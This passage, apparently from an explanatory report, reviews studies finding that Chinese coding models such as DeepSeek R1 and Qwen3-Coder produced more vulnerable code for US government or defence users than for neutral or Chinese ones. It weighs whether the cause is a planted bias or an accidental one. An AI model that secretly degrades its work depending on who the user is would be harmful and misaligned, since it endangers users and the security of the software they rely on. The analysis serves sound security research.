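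DeepSeek made R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose weights it had already published, but CrowdStrike doesn't report comparing R1 with that base model. It compared R1 with models from Western companies, which helps show whether the tasks were unusually hard but can't isolate what DeepSeek's training changed. A smaller version, made by training a Llama model on R1's answers, often showed even stronger biases. Comparing that version with the original Llama model would come much closer to measuring an excess shift.

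Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports similar findings for Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model. In Booz Allen's tests, it produced about 130% more vulnerabilities for a US government user than for a neutral one. Two other Chinese models showed smaller increases. A fourth, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models tested, while the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote more secure code for the government user. Booz Allen says its evidence doesn't establish a backdoor or deliberate insertion of flaws.

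In October 2026 the AI security company Hirundo reported that 70% of the applications Qwen3-Coder wrote for a US defence contractor were vulnerable, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) gives the headline figure as 19%, which is the relative increase; the absolute gap is 11 percentage points. Reliably detecting a gap of that size takes about 300 applications per customer. According to the Russian article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), the gap disappeared after an adjustment to the model. This suggests that the cause was in the model rather than the programming tasks, but such an adjustment could remove an accidental bias as well as a planted one.
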